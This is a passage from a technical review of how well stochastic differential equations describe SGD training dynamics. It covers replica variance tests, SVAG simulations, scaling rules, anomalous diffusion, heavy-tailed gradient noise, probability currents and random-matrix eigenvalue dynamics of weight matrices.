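Two models were small enough for the whole Hessian to be computed. One was a digit classifier with 386 weights, run as 1,000 replicas. The other was a transformer with 960 weights that learned to shift each character of Shakespeare's text by one place in the alphabet. The largest curvatures were about 6 and 217, but most were close to zero. In both models, as predicted, replicas stayed near their starting point along the sharp directions and kept spreading along the flat or slightly downward-curving ones for as long as the recordings lasted. The covariance matrix was also nearly diagonal in the basis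 of Hessian eigenvectors, so fluctuations along different directions were almost independent.

The predicted variances had the right pattern across directions but the wrong overall size, because the theory contains an unknown constant γ, the ratio of gradient noise to curvature. The standard SDE predicts the same pattern.

Ignashin and colleagues ran a stricter test on a transformer with 6.6 million weights, trained on Wikipedia text. They followed 50 replicas along its 20 sharpest directions at learning rates of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01. They estimated γ from the variance at the lowest rate and kept it fixed for the other two. The full discrete formula then had a median error below 10%. The standard SDE agreed with that formula to within 3% at the lowest rate but underestimated the measured variance by about 23% at the highest.

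This is some of the most direct evidence against the standard SDE at finite learning rates. With a curvature of 50, the tenfold increase in learning rate should raise the variance tenfold under the standard SDE and about thirteenfold under the discrete formula. These ratios do not depend on γ, but the predicted variances do. Estimating γ from the gradient noise instead gave a value 19% lower, which would have made the discrete formula's prediction about a fifth too low as well.

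The test covers little of the network, though. All 20 curvatures lay between 46.5 and 55.8, too narrow a range to confirm the theory's prediction that variance is independent of curvature in sharp directions. Nobody measured the spreading directions at this scale. The model was also poorly trained, with a validation loss of 6.63, which corresponds to choosing among about 760 equally likely tokens.

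Ignashin and colleagues drew their batches with replacement, as their theory requires. In the 386-weight classifier, they also tried drawing without replacement, which is closer to normal practice. The average path hardly changed, but the variance between replicas fell sharply. This would be expected, because every replica has seen the same examples by the end of a pass through the data, so much of the noise cancels. An SDE with independent noise could therefore predict the average path of ordinary training well but greatly overestimate the variance between replicas.

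### Simulating the SDE with altered gradients

Another test is to simulate the SDE and compare the results with actual training. Direct simulation takes a lot of computation because every small step requires the gradient on the whole dataset and its covariance. With 50,000 images and batches of 128, the full gradient alone takes as much computation as the gradients of about 391 batches.

Li, Malladi and Arora first tested a method that keeps SGD's step size but replaces the batch noise with Gaussian noise of the same covariance. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this method reached a test accuracy of 89.3%, compared with 89.4% for SGD and 75.5% for gradient descent without noise. The exact shape of the noise therefore made little difference to accuracy, but the experiment did not test whether the finite step size mattered.

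Stochastic variance amplified gradient (SVAG) approaches the SDE by taking shorter steps with amplified noise. It replaces each SGD step with l steps that use two batches each. As l grows, the error from finite steps shrinks. The noise over any fixed stretch of training also becomes more nearly Gaussian, because its accumulated third moment falls in proportion to (3l − 1)/(2l²), to 34% of the SGD value at l = 4 and 9% at l = 16.

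Reducing the learning rate and batch size together keeps the drift and diffusion unchanged, but it also preserves the accumulated third moment, so the limit can be a process with jumps instead of Brownian motion. SVAG avoids this with a reasonable amount of computation. At l = 16 it uses 32 batches per SGD step, while direct simulation with equally short steps would need over 6,000, as well as the covariance calculations.

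Li, Malladi and Arora increased l up to 32 and compared accuracy curves for two common types of image classifier, residual networks (PreResNet) and VGG networks. Batch normalisation rescales signals inside a network using statistics from the whole batch, while group normalisation does so using each image separately.

| Dataset | Networks | Batch size | Learning rate at start | SVAG compared with SGD |
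|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PreResNet-32 and VGG-16, several versions | 128 | 0.8 | Similar |
| CIFAR-10 | PreResNet-32, batch normalisation | 1,024 | 6.4 | Different |
| CIFAR-100 | PreResNet-32 (wide) and VGG-19, batch normalisation | 128 | 0.8 | Similar |
| CIFAR-100 | PreResNet-32 (wide) and VGG-19, group normalisation | 128 | 0.8 | SVAG more accurate |
| Street-view house numbers | PreResNet-32, batch or group normalisation | 128 | 0.8 | Similar |
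| Street-view house numbers | PreResNet-32, group normalisation | 1,024 | 6.4 | Different |

The agreement on CIFAR-10 also held when the learning rate rose and fell in cycles or followed a cosine curve. The failures on CIFAR-100 occurred even with an ordinary batch size and learning rate.

These 2021 results concern accuracy and are much weaker evidence about the distribution of the weights. In the same study, drawing batches with replacement, without replacement or by shuffling gave similar accuracy. However, Ignashin and colleagues found that the sampling method strongly affects the variance between replicas, a difference that a test based on accuracy would not detect.

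Later comparisons of other quantities have had mixed results. Schmid and Murray cite work by Andreyev and Beneventano in which SDEs used in place of SGD, even when simulated with finite steps, did not settle at the same curvature as SGD. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports almost identical final losses from an SDE, an exact formula for SGD and simulated SGD runs, but for a model much simpler than a neural network. Each SGD step in that model multiplies the mean square of a weight by (1 − ηa)² and adds a fixed amount of noise, where η is the learning rate and a is the curvature. The SDE replaces this factor with roughly e^(−2ηa), so the two should agree closely whenever ηa is small.

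### Adaptive optimisers

*On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (Malladi, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) extended SVAG to Adam and RMSprop. RMSprop rescales each weight's gradient much as Adam does, but does not average the gradients themselves.

Suppose that a gradient has mean g and much larger noise with standard deviation σ. RMSprop divides the gradient by about σ, so each step moves the weight by −ηg/σ on average and adds noise with variance η². The SDEs that Malladi and colleagues derive therefore advance time by η² per step, rather than by η as for SGD. They also include the optimiser's running averages as extra variables. The approximation requires the noise to be much larger than the mean gradient.

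The adapted SVAG multiplies the noise covariance by l² and takes l² steps for each original one. At l = 8, this means 64 steps and 128 batches. For a 50-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, its results stayed close to Adam's up to l = 8. Malladi and colleagues compared accuracy, gradient size and the trace of the gradient-noise covariance. The trace is a more relevant check on an SDE because it measures the total noise strength, although it does not show how the noise is distributed across directions. They report similar agreement in other settings, including language models.

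### Why scaling rules are a weaker test

Under the linear scaling rule for SGD, practitioners who multiply the batch size by κ also multiply the learning rate by κ and keep the number of passes through the data fixed. According to the standard SDE, this should work because the diffusion, which is proportional to η/b, and the total training time both stay the same.

For RMSprop, making the batch κ times larger divides σ by √κ. Multiplying η by √κ and dividing the number of steps by κ then preserves the total drift and variance. Malladi and colleagues derive this square-root rule for Adam too, with matching changes to its averaging settings. When they raised the batch size from 256 to 8,192 on CIFAR-10, accuracy changed by at most 3 percentage points. In larger experiments, image accuracy differed by at most 1.5 points between small and large batches, and perplexity, a measure of a language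 model's uncertainty, differed by at most 0.5.

Results that confirm the linear rule are useful in practice, but they barely constrain the coefficients of an SDE. The rule still follows if the true covariance Σ(θ) is replaced with any other matrix A(θ), so that the diffusion is ηA/b, even if A makes the noise ten times too large or puts it in entirely the wrong directions. The drift could be wrong as well, provided it does not depend on the learning rate or batch size. A replica experiment that measured the variance along each direction would reveal the error in A.

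A scaling rule can hold even where the SDE fails. In an example by Li, Malladi and Arora, the gradient on each training example is a random count from a Poisson distribution with mean 1, whatever the weights are. If the learning rate is proportional to the batch size, the total movement after a fixed number of examples has the same distribution for every batch size, so the linear scaling rule is exact. But the true movement is never upwards, while under the SDE it has a 2.3% probability of being upwards after four examples. The mean and variance are the same in both cases, so comparing those two moments would not reveal the problem either.

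Other scaling relations follow from a symmetry of the network and can be derived without an SDE. If normalisation makes a network's output independent of the length of its weight vector, then doubling the starting weights, quadrupling the learning rate and dividing the weight decay by four gives exactly the same outputs at every step for the same batches. Itin (2026), in *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning*, uses such an exact rescaling to explain a relation between entropy and training settings that resembles a law of thermodynamics. The derivation does not require the weights to be in thermal equilibrium. The relation had agreed with measurements on a residual network to within about 3%.

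A scaling rule's failure is more informative than its success. The linear rule must work if the SDE is accurate at both batch sizes, so a clear failure means that the SDE is inaccurate for at least one of them. Li, Malladi and Arora used the ratio of gradient noise to squared gradient in a small-batch run to predict the batch size beyond which the rule should fail. In several image classifiers, test error began to rise near the predicted batch size.

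## Long single runs: memory, heavy tails and anomalous diffusion

Near the end of training, a single long run may spend thousands of steps in the same region. Researchers can use those steps to test the assumptions behind every fitted SDE, namely that the next increment depends only on the present state and that the noise has a finite variance that adds up steadily over time. Several groups have reported apparent failures of these assumptions, usually after measuring how far the weights travel.

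### Mean squared displacement

The mean squared displacement over a lag τ is the average of |θ(t + τ) − θ(t)|² over many starting times t. For Brownian motion it grows in proportion to τ. If it grows as τ^α, the exponent α is the slope of the curve when both axes are logarithmic. Physicists call motion with α above 1 superdiffusion, motion with α below 1 subdiffusion, and both anomalous diffusion.

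An exponent other than 1 can look like a refutation of the SDE, but ordinary SDEs produce such exponents too. With a constant drift f and diffusion D, the mean squared displacement of one weight is

f²τ² + Dτ,

so the exponent rises from 1 at short lags to 2 at long ones. It is 1.09 when the drift term is a tenth of the diffusion term, 1.5 when they are equal and 1.91 when the drift term is ten times larger.

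Confinement has the opposite effect. Around a minimum with curvature λ, the mean squared displacement of a settled weight with variance V is 2V(1 − e^(−λτ)) at lag τ, which levels off as τ grows. The sum over many directions can look like a power law even though each direction follows a plain Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. For example, if V is the same in every direction and the number of directions with curvature above λ falls as λ^(−0.8), the total grows as τ^0.8 for all lags between the shortest and longest relaxation times.

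Momentum makes successive steps similar, so the weights at first move almost in a straight line. On a flat loss with a momentum of 0.9, the mean squared displacement over ten steps is 73 times that over one step, which gives an exponent of 1.86. Noise that changes during training also affects the exponent. If a learning-rate schedule makes the diffusion fall as 1/√t, the squared distance from the starting point grows as √t, which gives an exponent of 0.5.

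### From faster to slower than normal

Chen, Qu and Gong (2021), in *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks*, trained image classifiers with 14 to 110 layers for 500 epochs, using SGD without momentum. Their main example was a 14-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with batches of 1,024 and a learning rate of 0.1. They computed the mean squared displacement in 1,000-step windows starting at different points in training.

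In the early windows, the exponent was below 1 at short lags and above 1 at longer ones. The superdiffusive part shrank as training went on, and after about 21,000 steps the exponent was 0.78. The motion was still subdiffusive in runs extended to 5,000 epochs. The pattern was similar across networks, and varying the batch size from 128 to 1,024 changed the early exponent by at most about 15%.

Chen and colleagues attribute the early superdiffusion to occasional large jumps across a rough, fractal-like loss surface, which would help SGD escape sharp minima. Drift is a simpler explanation for much of the superdiffusion. Their measure does not subtract an average path, so ordinary descent counts as displacement. At a learning rate of 0.001, the early exponent was 2, the value for steady movement in one direction.

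The late exponent could come from confinement along directions with many different curvatures. The early subdiffusion at short lags may have a different cause. If the group shuffled the data, as is usual, much of the noise would cancel within each epoch, which lasts only 49 steps with 50,000 images and batches of 1,024. In two of the networks, superdiffusion took over at shorter lags when batches were larger, as expected if the length of an epoch sets that lag.

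### A particle with position and velocity

In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues studied networks that keep moving after their performance has stopped improving. They start from SGD with momentum β, which updates a velocity v and then the weights. Without weight decay, the rule is

vₙ₊₁ = βvₙ − g(θₙ) and θₙ₊₁ = θₙ + ηvₙ₊₁.

Eliminating the velocity gives

(θₙ₊₁ − θₙ)/η − β(θₙ − θₙ₋₁)/η = −g(θₙ).

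By Taylor expansion, the first fraction is about θ̇ + ½ηθ̈ and the second about θ̇ − ½ηθ̈, where dots stand for time derivatives. The result is

½η(1 + β)θ̈ + (1 − β)θ̇ = −∇L + noise,

the equation of a particle with mass ½η(1 + β) and friction 1 − β. A mass of ½η remains even without momentum, in agreement with the second time derivative in Schmid and Murray's equations. Written as an SDE in position and velocity, this is

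dθ = v dt,

dv = −[2/(η(1 + β))] [∇L + (1 − β)v] dt + [2/((1 + β)√η)] √C dW.

Noise enters only through the velocity. Along a direction of curvature λ, the particle oscillates as it settles if λ exceeds (1 − β)²/(2η(1 + β)). With a learning rate η of 0.0001 and a momentum β of 0.9, that threshold is about 26.

Kunin and colleagues tested the theory by continuing to train a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. They assumed that the gradient-noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian, in which case the weights should spread equally along sharp and flatter directions. They compared the sharpest direction with the thirtieth sharpest, which had about a sixth of its curvature. The weights spread about equally along both, and plots of position against velocity showed noisy rotations at different rates. The theory predicted both results, though the checks were qualitative.

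The SDE predicts a mean squared step of η²/(b(1 − β²)) times a constant. With the constant estimated from one run, the formula matched runs with learning rates η from 0.00001 to 0.001, batch sizes b from 32 to 1,024 and momentum β from 0.8 to 0.99. This confirms that the total gradient noise hardly changed between settings. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the SDE, because nearly constant noise of any shape would give the same formula.

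The exponent of the squared distance from the starting weights was harder to explain. It fell with higher learning rates, which the theory explains by oscillations that partly undo earlier movement. It also varied with batch size, although in the theory batch size does not affect the damping. The exponent increased more and more slowly as the group fitted longer stretches of the same ResNet-18 run.

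A single power law has a fixed exponent, so it cannot produce a rising one. Kunin and colleagues suggest a sum of power laws in which the fastest-growing one eventually dominates. A small leftover drift would produce such a sum, with terms in τ and τ². Their own model would not produce one after the process has settled, because a particle in a quadratic valley stays within a limited region and its mean squared displacement must level off. The rising exponent is therefore better evidence that the run had not settled than that its noise was unusual.

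### A fractional equation

In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) take anomalous diffusion more literally, treating the loss surface as a porous material whose dead ends and narrow passages slow the weights down. They replace the ordinary time derivative in the Fokker–Planck equation with a fractional derivative of order between 0 and 1. This derivative is a weighted integral over all past rates of change, so the density's future depends on its history as well as its present form.

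In their theory, the exponent of the mean squared displacement is the spectral dimension divided by the local learning coefficient. The spectral dimension describes how quickly the weights explore the volume of nearby low-loss weights. The local learning coefficient describes how quickly that volume shrinks as the permitted loss approaches the minimum.

For three small language models, the reported values correspond to exponents between about 0.64 and 0.98. For three image classifiers, the exponents were below 0.01, so a thousandfold increase in time would raise the squared displacement by only about 6%. The straight-line fits had an r² of at least 0.98. However, Hennick and De Baerdemacker calculated the spectral dimension from the slope of the displacement curve, so a good fit does not test the formula for the exponent. Their prediction that the spectral dimension never exceeds the learning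 coefficient is equivalent to predicting that late training is not superdiffusive.

For ResNet-18, Kunin and colleagues found steady movement and a rising exponent, while the fractional account gives almost no movement and a fixed exponent. These results do not directly contradict each other, because the datasets and training procedures differed. An exponent near zero could also arise if the measured distance includes a large early movement and later steps barely change the total.

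A more basic objection to a fractional equation for the weights is that the full weight vector has no memory in SGD with independent batches and no momentum. The next weights depend only on the current weights and a fresh batch, even if the displacement curve looks strange. A fractional equation could still usefully summarize many directions with different relaxation times, but it would not describe the mechanism.

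### Memory within an epoch

Real training does have memory when batches are not independent. When an epoch of M batches uses every example once, the batch errors at fixed weights cancel over the epoch, so an error in one direction makes later errors in the opposite direction more likely. Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derive the covariance between the noise at two steps h apart, for h between 1 and M:

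−C (M − h)/(M(M − 1)).

The factor (M − h)/M is the probability that both steps fall in the same epoch. With 1,000 batches per epoch, the correlation between neighbouring steps is only about −0.001, but there are so many such pairs that together they cancel all the noise over an epoch.

This matters in flat directions, where the weights take longer than an epoch to relax. Kühn and Rosenow find a crossover at a curvature of

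λ_cross = 3(1 − β)/(ηM).

When λ is well above the crossover value λ_cross, the variance of the weights is the same as with independent batches. When λ is well below it, that variance is multiplied by λ/λ_cross. This helps explain how drawing without replacement affected Ignashin and colleagues' replicas.

Kühn and Rosenow tested the theory on a small convolutional network with about 137,000 weights. After training it on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, they followed it for another 20 epochs (20,000 steps) along the 5,000 sharpest directions. The measured correlations matched the formula closely. Below the crossover curvature of about 0.43, the variance grew with curvature to the power 1.08, while the predicted power was 1. They first had to subtract a steady drift of the weights that continued throughout the 20 epochs and would raise a displacement exponent.

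These results need not conflict with the equal spreading that Kunin and colleagues observed. Their ResNet-18 run had about 5,000 batches per epoch, which would put the crossover near a curvature of 0.6, and they examined only two of the sharpest directions.

### What memory does to Kramers–Moyal estimates

Momentum creates a different kind of memory, because the next step also depends on the velocity. The table gives the estimated diffusion in a flat direction, for 1,000 batches per epoch and a momentum of 0.9. Each entry is a fraction of the long-run diffusion with independent batches. Recordings start at random points within an epoch.

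| Steps between recordings | Momentum, independent batches | Shuffled batches, no momentum | Momentum and shuffled batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 500 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

Longer intervals between saved weights correct the diffusion estimate when training uses momentum without shuffling, and short intervals correct it when training uses shuffling without momentum. When training uses both, no interval gives the full value, and the best estimate, at around 100 steps, is about a fifth too low. If the weights are saved only at the end of every epoch, the estimated diffusion in a flat direction is close to zero, because the errors have cancelled by then.

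Shuffling also biases the drift estimate. Without momentum, shuffled noise pushes a weight away from its starting value and brings it back by the end of the epoch. In a regression on single steps, this return looks like a force towards a minimum. In a perfectly flat direction, the estimated slope is −3/(ηM), the negative of the crossover curvature. With a learning rate of η = 0.01 and M = 1,000 batches per epoch, the fitted equation would have a curvature of 0.3 where the true curvature is zero.

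In a settled run with a momentum of 0.9 and independent batches, regressing single steps on the weights gives a drift that is 19 times too small. The diffusion is too small by the same factor, so the fitted equation would have the correct long-run variance but move 19 times too slowly. Longer intervals help only if the weights relax slowly compared with the velocity, which requires ηλ to be much less than (1 − β)², or 0.01 for a momentum of 0.9. In sharper directions, the recorded state has to include the velocity.

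*Machine learning in and out of equilibrium* (Adhikari, Kabakçıoğlu and colleagues, 2023) removes the memory from shuffled SGD by looking only at the weights at the end of each epoch. Each epoch uses a fresh random order, so these weights depend on the past only through the previous epoch's final weights. Along a direction of small curvature λ, the variance added in an epoch is (ηλM)²/12 times what independent batches would add, which is about 1,200 times smaller if ηλM = 0.1.

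The average movement over an epoch also follows a modified loss. Per unit of training time, it descends

L − ¼η(M − 1)|∇L|²

plus a term that depends on the spread of the gradients across examples. The squared gradient has the opposite sign to the penalty in the second-order SDE, but the two results agree. Recording once per epoch adds the usual interval bias, equivalent to −¼ηM|∇L|², to the second-order penalty of +¼η|∇L|². Only the term for the spread comes from drawing without replacement, and it slightly shifts the minimum.

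### Heavy-tailed gradient noise

The standard SDE relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the sum of many independent errors with finite variance is approximately normal. In a 2019 analysis of the tails of gradient noise, which Kunin and colleagues summarise, Simsekli, Sagun and Gurbuzbalaban questioned this and proposed that the noise instead follows an α-stable distribution, where α is now the tail index. An index of 2 gives the normal distribution. With a lower index, the probability density falls as |x|^(−α−1) for large |x|, and the variance is infinite. The limit of many small steps would then be a process with jumps, which no choice of drift and diffusion can reproduce.

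Chen and colleagues found similar tails in the gradients of their residual network. The index of the fitted α-stable distribution was 1.09 in the first 1,000 steps and 1.58 in the last 1,000. Over the first 21,000 steps it was 1.465, and a likelihood comparison overwhelmingly favoured the α-stable distribution over a single normal one.

That comparison rules out one normal distribution for all the gradients, but the SDE does not require one. The 95% confidence interval for the index of 1.465 is less than 0.0004 wide, far too narrow for a single weight over 21,000 steps, so the fit must combine many weights, whose noise levels differ. If every weight has normal noise but one in a hundred has a standard deviation ten times larger, the average fourth power of the combined data is about 25 times that of a normal distribution with the same variance. The fits also used the whole batch gradient,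 including its systematic part, and combined data from different stages of training.

One argument for finite variance is that a finite dataset has only finitely many batches, so at fixed weights the batch gradient takes finitely many values and its variance is finite. Kunin and colleagues assume finite variance while acknowledging the dispute. Adhikari and colleagues use a normal approximation, which they say their numerical examples support. Li, Malladi and Arora found that normal noise with the same covariance trained a classifier about as well as real batch noise. But a finite variance can still be large enough to make the normal approximation poor for thousands of steps.

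The weights can develop heavy tails even when the gradient noise is normal at each fixed setting of the weights. This happens in Ignashin and colleagues' random quadratic loss, with the earlier settings that made the variance of SGD diverge. After a long time, the probability of a deviation beyond x falls roughly as x^(−1.7) for SGD and as x^(−2.1) for the standard SDE. An ordinary SDE with state-dependent diffusion can therefore produce power-law tails without jumps. The heavy-tailed losses among Schmid and Murray's small-batch replicas might have a similar origin.

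A better test would keep the weights fixed, draw many batches and examine the noise in each weight separately. Varying the batch size would provide another check, because making a batch four times larger halves the typical size of noise with finite variance but divides that of α-stable noise with an index of 1.465 by only about 1.55.

### Diffusion estimates when the variance is very large

If the variance is infinite, the average squared increment does not converge as the record grows, so the estimated diffusion depends as much on the record's length and spacing as on the noise. For an index of 1.465, collecting 100 times more increments typically makes the estimate about five times larger, because the longer record contains more extreme steps. Recording 100 times less often has a similar effect.

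A finite but very large variance causes a different problem. Suppose the noise normally has variance 1 and one step in 10,000 adds a kick of size 100. The true variance is 2. About 90% of records with 1,000 steps contain no kick, so their estimated variance is near 1, while a record with one kick gives an estimate of about 11. Hardly any record of this length gives an estimate near 2, and the usual error bars would not reveal the problem.

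The median size of the increments is more stable and can help decide whether an SDE is appropriate. If the variance is finite and the record is long enough, the median in a flat direction with independent batches should grow tenfold when the interval becomes 100 times longer. With an index of 1.465, it would grow about 23-fold. If the growth is tenfold only at long intervals, an SDE may still describe the slow motion, with its diffusion estimated at those intervals.

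### Persistent currents in weight space

Even when the distribution of the weights has stopped changing, the weights may circulate in a preferred direction. The Fokker–Planck equation describes this with a probability current, which for one weight is fp − ½∂(Dp)/∂x. Once the distribution has settled, equal amounts of probability enter and leave every region, so the current is either zero everywhere, which is called detailed balance, or flows in loops.

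Adhikari and colleagues show that SGD generally produces loops, because its noise comes from the data and has no reason to match the shape of the drift. Near a minimum with Hessian H, the settled covariance V of the weights satisfies

HV + VH = D,

and the circulation is

½(HV − VH).

Each entry of this matrix is the average signed area the path sweeps out per unit of training time in the plane of two weights.

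If two directions have curvatures 1 and 3, and the gradient noise has variance 1 in each and a correlation of 0.5 between them, then the covariance of the two weights is 0.125η and they circulate at a rate of −0.125η, where the minus sign means clockwise. The circulation would be zero if the curvatures were equal or the noise uncorrelated. A common assumption in the theory of SGD is that the noise covariance has the same eigenvectors as the Hessian, which therefore rules out circulation.

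Entropy production measures how easily one could distinguish a recording of the run from the same recording played backwards. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the path's probability to that of the reversed path. In the example, it averages one third per unit of training time. Adhikari and colleagues prove that its distribution obeys a fluctuation theorem, under which a value of −3, for instance, is only e^(−3), or about 5%, as likely as +3. They confirm such relations in a small regression network and a digit classifier.

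The thermodynamic uncertainty relation gives a general lower bound on the error in measuring a current from a run of a given length. In the example, it implies that estimating the circulation to within 20% takes at least 150 units of training time, or 15,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01.

Kunin and colleagues instead plotted rotations between position and velocity along the same direction, as in any oscillating spring. A spring's motion looks normal in reverse once the velocity changes sign, so this kind of rotation does not show that the weights themselves circulate.

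*Identifiable learning of dissipative dynamics* (2025) studies stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a variant of SGD that adds independent noise of equal strength to every weight. Entropy production fell to negligible levels as the batch size increased. The added noise explains this, since it dominates when batch noise is weak, and training with the added noise alone would satisfy detailed balance. In plain SGD near a minimum, larger batches shrink all the noise by the same factor, so the standard SDE predicts no change in entropy production.

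Recent work also links irreversibility to how training proceeds. Huang and Deng review arguments that currents push the weights sideways and keep them exploring wide valleys. In the linear example, the current follows curves of equal probability, so it moves the weights around the valley but not out of it. *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* (2026) derives a force that favours trajectories with low entropy production. The force preserves rotational symmetries but generally breaks others, such as the symmetry of the two-weight network under doubling a and halving b. This is consistent with the exact calculation for that network, in which SGD slowly reduces a² − b² even though the loss depends only on ab.

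### Drifts that are not gradients

A persistent current can arise even when the drift is a gradient. In the example with curvatures 1 and 3, the drift is exactly −∇L, and the correlated noise causes the circulation. Methods that infer the drift from the long-run density by assuming detailed balance would get this example wrong, returning −0.77θ₁ − 0.92θ₂ as the drift of the first weight instead of −θ₁.

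Other recovered drifts really are not gradients. Suppose that someone records y₁ = θ₁ and y₂ = θ₁ + θ₂ in the same example. Their drifts are

−y₁ and 2y₁ − 3y₂.

If these were minus the derivatives of a single function, the derivative of the first with respect to y₂ would equal that of the second with respect to y₁, but the two are 0 and 2. Order parameters are usually combinations of weights, often nonlinear ones, so their drift can also fail to be the gradient of a function, even if the weights follow the standard SDE exactly. The same happens with momentum, because the velocity enters the equation for the position with coefficient 1, while the position enters the equation for the velocity through the curvature.

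A library built from the derivatives of a single potential cannot represent such equations. It is safer to fit each component of the drift with its own coefficients and then compare the cross-derivatives. If they agree within their errors, a refit with a single potential needs fewer coefficients. For two variables and a library of all linear and quadratic terms, separate fits need ten coefficients, while a cubic potential needs seven.

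## Singular values and entries of weight matrices

Anyone can compute the singular values of a weight matrix W from saved checkpoints alone, without the training data, whereas overlaps and mode amplitudes also require a known target.

Rotating W on either side changes the output and input directions uₖ and vₖ of its singular components but not the singular values sₖ. Reordering the hidden units is a special case of this, so it no longer prevents us from comparing runs if we use singular values. Rescaling still does, since in the network with two weights a and b, doubling a and halving b changes both layers' singular values but not the function.

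The gradient changes the singular value sₖ at a rate of −uₖᵀ(∇L)vₖ, which depends on the singular vectors uₖ and vₖ and on the other layers. An SDE in the singular values alone therefore needs further assumptions to be closed.

### Why eigenvalues repel

Take a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix that is diagonal at the moment, with eigenvalues x₁ > x₂. A small random kick adds e₁ and e₂ to the diagonal entries and e to both off-diagonal ones. The new eigenvalues are approximately

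x₁ + e₁ + e²/(x₁ − x₂) and x₂ + e₂ − e²/(x₁ − x₂).

The noise terms e₁ and e₂ average to zero, but e² is never negative. On average, the noise therefore pushes the eigenvalues apart, more strongly when they are close, and this effect is the extra drift term in Itô's lemma.

In a larger matrix, every pair of eigenvalues repels in this way. Suppose that the noise looks the same in every rotated basis, which for a symmetric matrix means that diagonal entries receive twice the variance of off-diagonal ones. If q is the variance that an off-diagonal entry gains per unit of training time, the eigenvalue xᵢ has

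drift Kᵢ + q Σⱼ≠ᵢ 1/(xᵢ − xⱼ) and diffusion 2q,

where Kᵢ is the gradient's contribution. This process is called Dyson Brownian motion, after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who studied it in 1962. For SGD, q = ηA/b, where A is the variance of the gradient noise from one example in an off-diagonal entry. The repulsion and the diffusion are therefore both proportional to η/b, and the repulsion coefficient is always half the diffusion.

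If two eigenvalues have the same target and the gradient pulls each towards it at a rate Ω times its distance, the gap y between them settles into a density proportional to

y e^(−Ωy²/(4q)),

with mean √(πq/Ω). Dividing each gap by the mean removes both constants and leaves a single curve, the Wigner surmise.

### Tests with known targets

In *Stochastic weight matrix dynamics during learning and Dyson Brownian motion*, Aarts, Lucini and Park tested these predictions on a Gaussian restricted Boltzmann machine. This model learns to generate data like its training data, and has one weight matrix, W, connecting a layer of visible units to a layer of hidden units. Each layer had ten units, and the target eigenvalues of WᵀW were 9 − κ for ten known values of κ between 4 and 8. Eight of these targets formed four identical pairs, which the machine should be unable to learn exactly because the eigenvalues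 repel each other.

They trained 7,500 machines for each setting, with learning rates from 0.01 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 4 to 64. The gaps within all four pairs, divided by the mean, followed the Wigner surmise. The theory also predicts that the width of each pair's distribution is proportional to √((η/b)(9 − κ)), so the pair with κ = 4.38 should be 1.8 times as wide as the pair with κ = 7.62. The data followed this rule as the learning rate and batch size varied independently.

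The theory thus predicted the shapes of the distributions and the way their widths scale. Aarts, Lucini and Park fitted the width and centre of each distribution and the overall constant in the scaling rule. They also derived the gradient's drift for this model,

K(x) = x[1/κ − 1/(9 − x)],

in suitably rescaled time, but the histograms of final eigenvalues do not test how fast the eigenvalues move.

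The match with the Wigner surmise is weaker evidence for Dyson's equation than it looks. The gap between the eigenvalues of a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix is zero only if the diagonal entries are equal and the off-diagonal entry is zero. Both rarely hold at once, so small gaps are rare in almost any collection of random symmetric matrices, whatever process produced them. The scaling with η/b is better evidence, though many SDEs with noise proportional to η/b would share it.

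Their second test used a linear teacher–student model with symmetric 2 × 2 matrices. SGD's own noise vanishes in this model as the student approaches the teacher, so they added noise by hand. For a teacher with two equal eigenvalues, the predicted mean gap is √π, or 1.77, times √(ηA/b), and the fitted factor was 1.87. Finite steps can explain the difference, because each step multiplies the student's error by 1 − η, which raises the final variance by a factor of 1/(1 − ½η). A learning rate of about 0.2 would account for the whole difference. The added noise had the symmetry that Dyson's derivation requires, so the test checks the mathematics and the simulation but not whether SGD's own noise has that symmetry.

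Park, Favoni and colleagues (2024), in *Random Matrix Theory for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, added a second, fixed layer on top of the student. This layer, which is the same for teacher and student, changed the drift, so the two eigenvalues changed at different speeds and had distributions of different widths. A density with one width did not fit the high peak and wide tails of the histogram, but a density with two fitted widths did. They again added the noise by hand.

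### A nonlinear network and a small GPT

In *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent*, Park, Lucini and Aarts (2025) moved to a network with two hidden layers and a nonlinear activation function, and trained only its middle matrix. Their equation for each eigenvalue gives every pair of eigenvalues its own repulsion strength. The coefficients change with the weights in a complicated way, so they replaced the system with one equation for the average gap between eigenvalues. When η/b is large, repulsion overcomes the gradient's pull and the gap keeps growing. They report that the predicted boundary of this regime agrees well with simulations using 100 teacher networks per setting.

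However, all of these simulations varied the learning rate while keeping the batch size at 4. Training began to fail at η/b of about 1, or a learning rate of about 4. At that rate, even full-batch gradient descent is unstable wherever the curvature exceeds 0.5. Repeating the runs with larger batches would show whether noise or step size causes the transition.

The evidence from transformers is weaker still. *Dyson Brownian motion and random matrix dynamics of weight matrices during learning* follows the attention matrices of a small GPT with about 210,000 weights. Once the eigenvalues were rescaled to even out their density, the gaps between them agreed well with the Wigner surmise after 1,000 and 5,000 training steps. They also agreed before training began, because the initial weights are random, so we cannot conclude that SGD's noise produced the later agreement.

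The overall spectrum did change during training. At the start it followed the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which describes the eigenvalues of WᵀW for a large random W. By the end, about 15–25% of the eigenvalues lay in a tail beyond the fitted distribution. The study fitted the bulk's width and its share of the spectrum, and had no prediction for the drift. It also did not test the scaling with η/b, because it used AdamW, a version of Adam, whose step sizes adapt during training.

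### An SDE for singular values

Olsen and colleagues wrote an SDE for the singular values themselves, assuming that every entry of the matrix receives independent noise of equal strength. For an m × n matrix with m ≥ n and diffusion D per entry, Itô's lemma gives sₖ the drift

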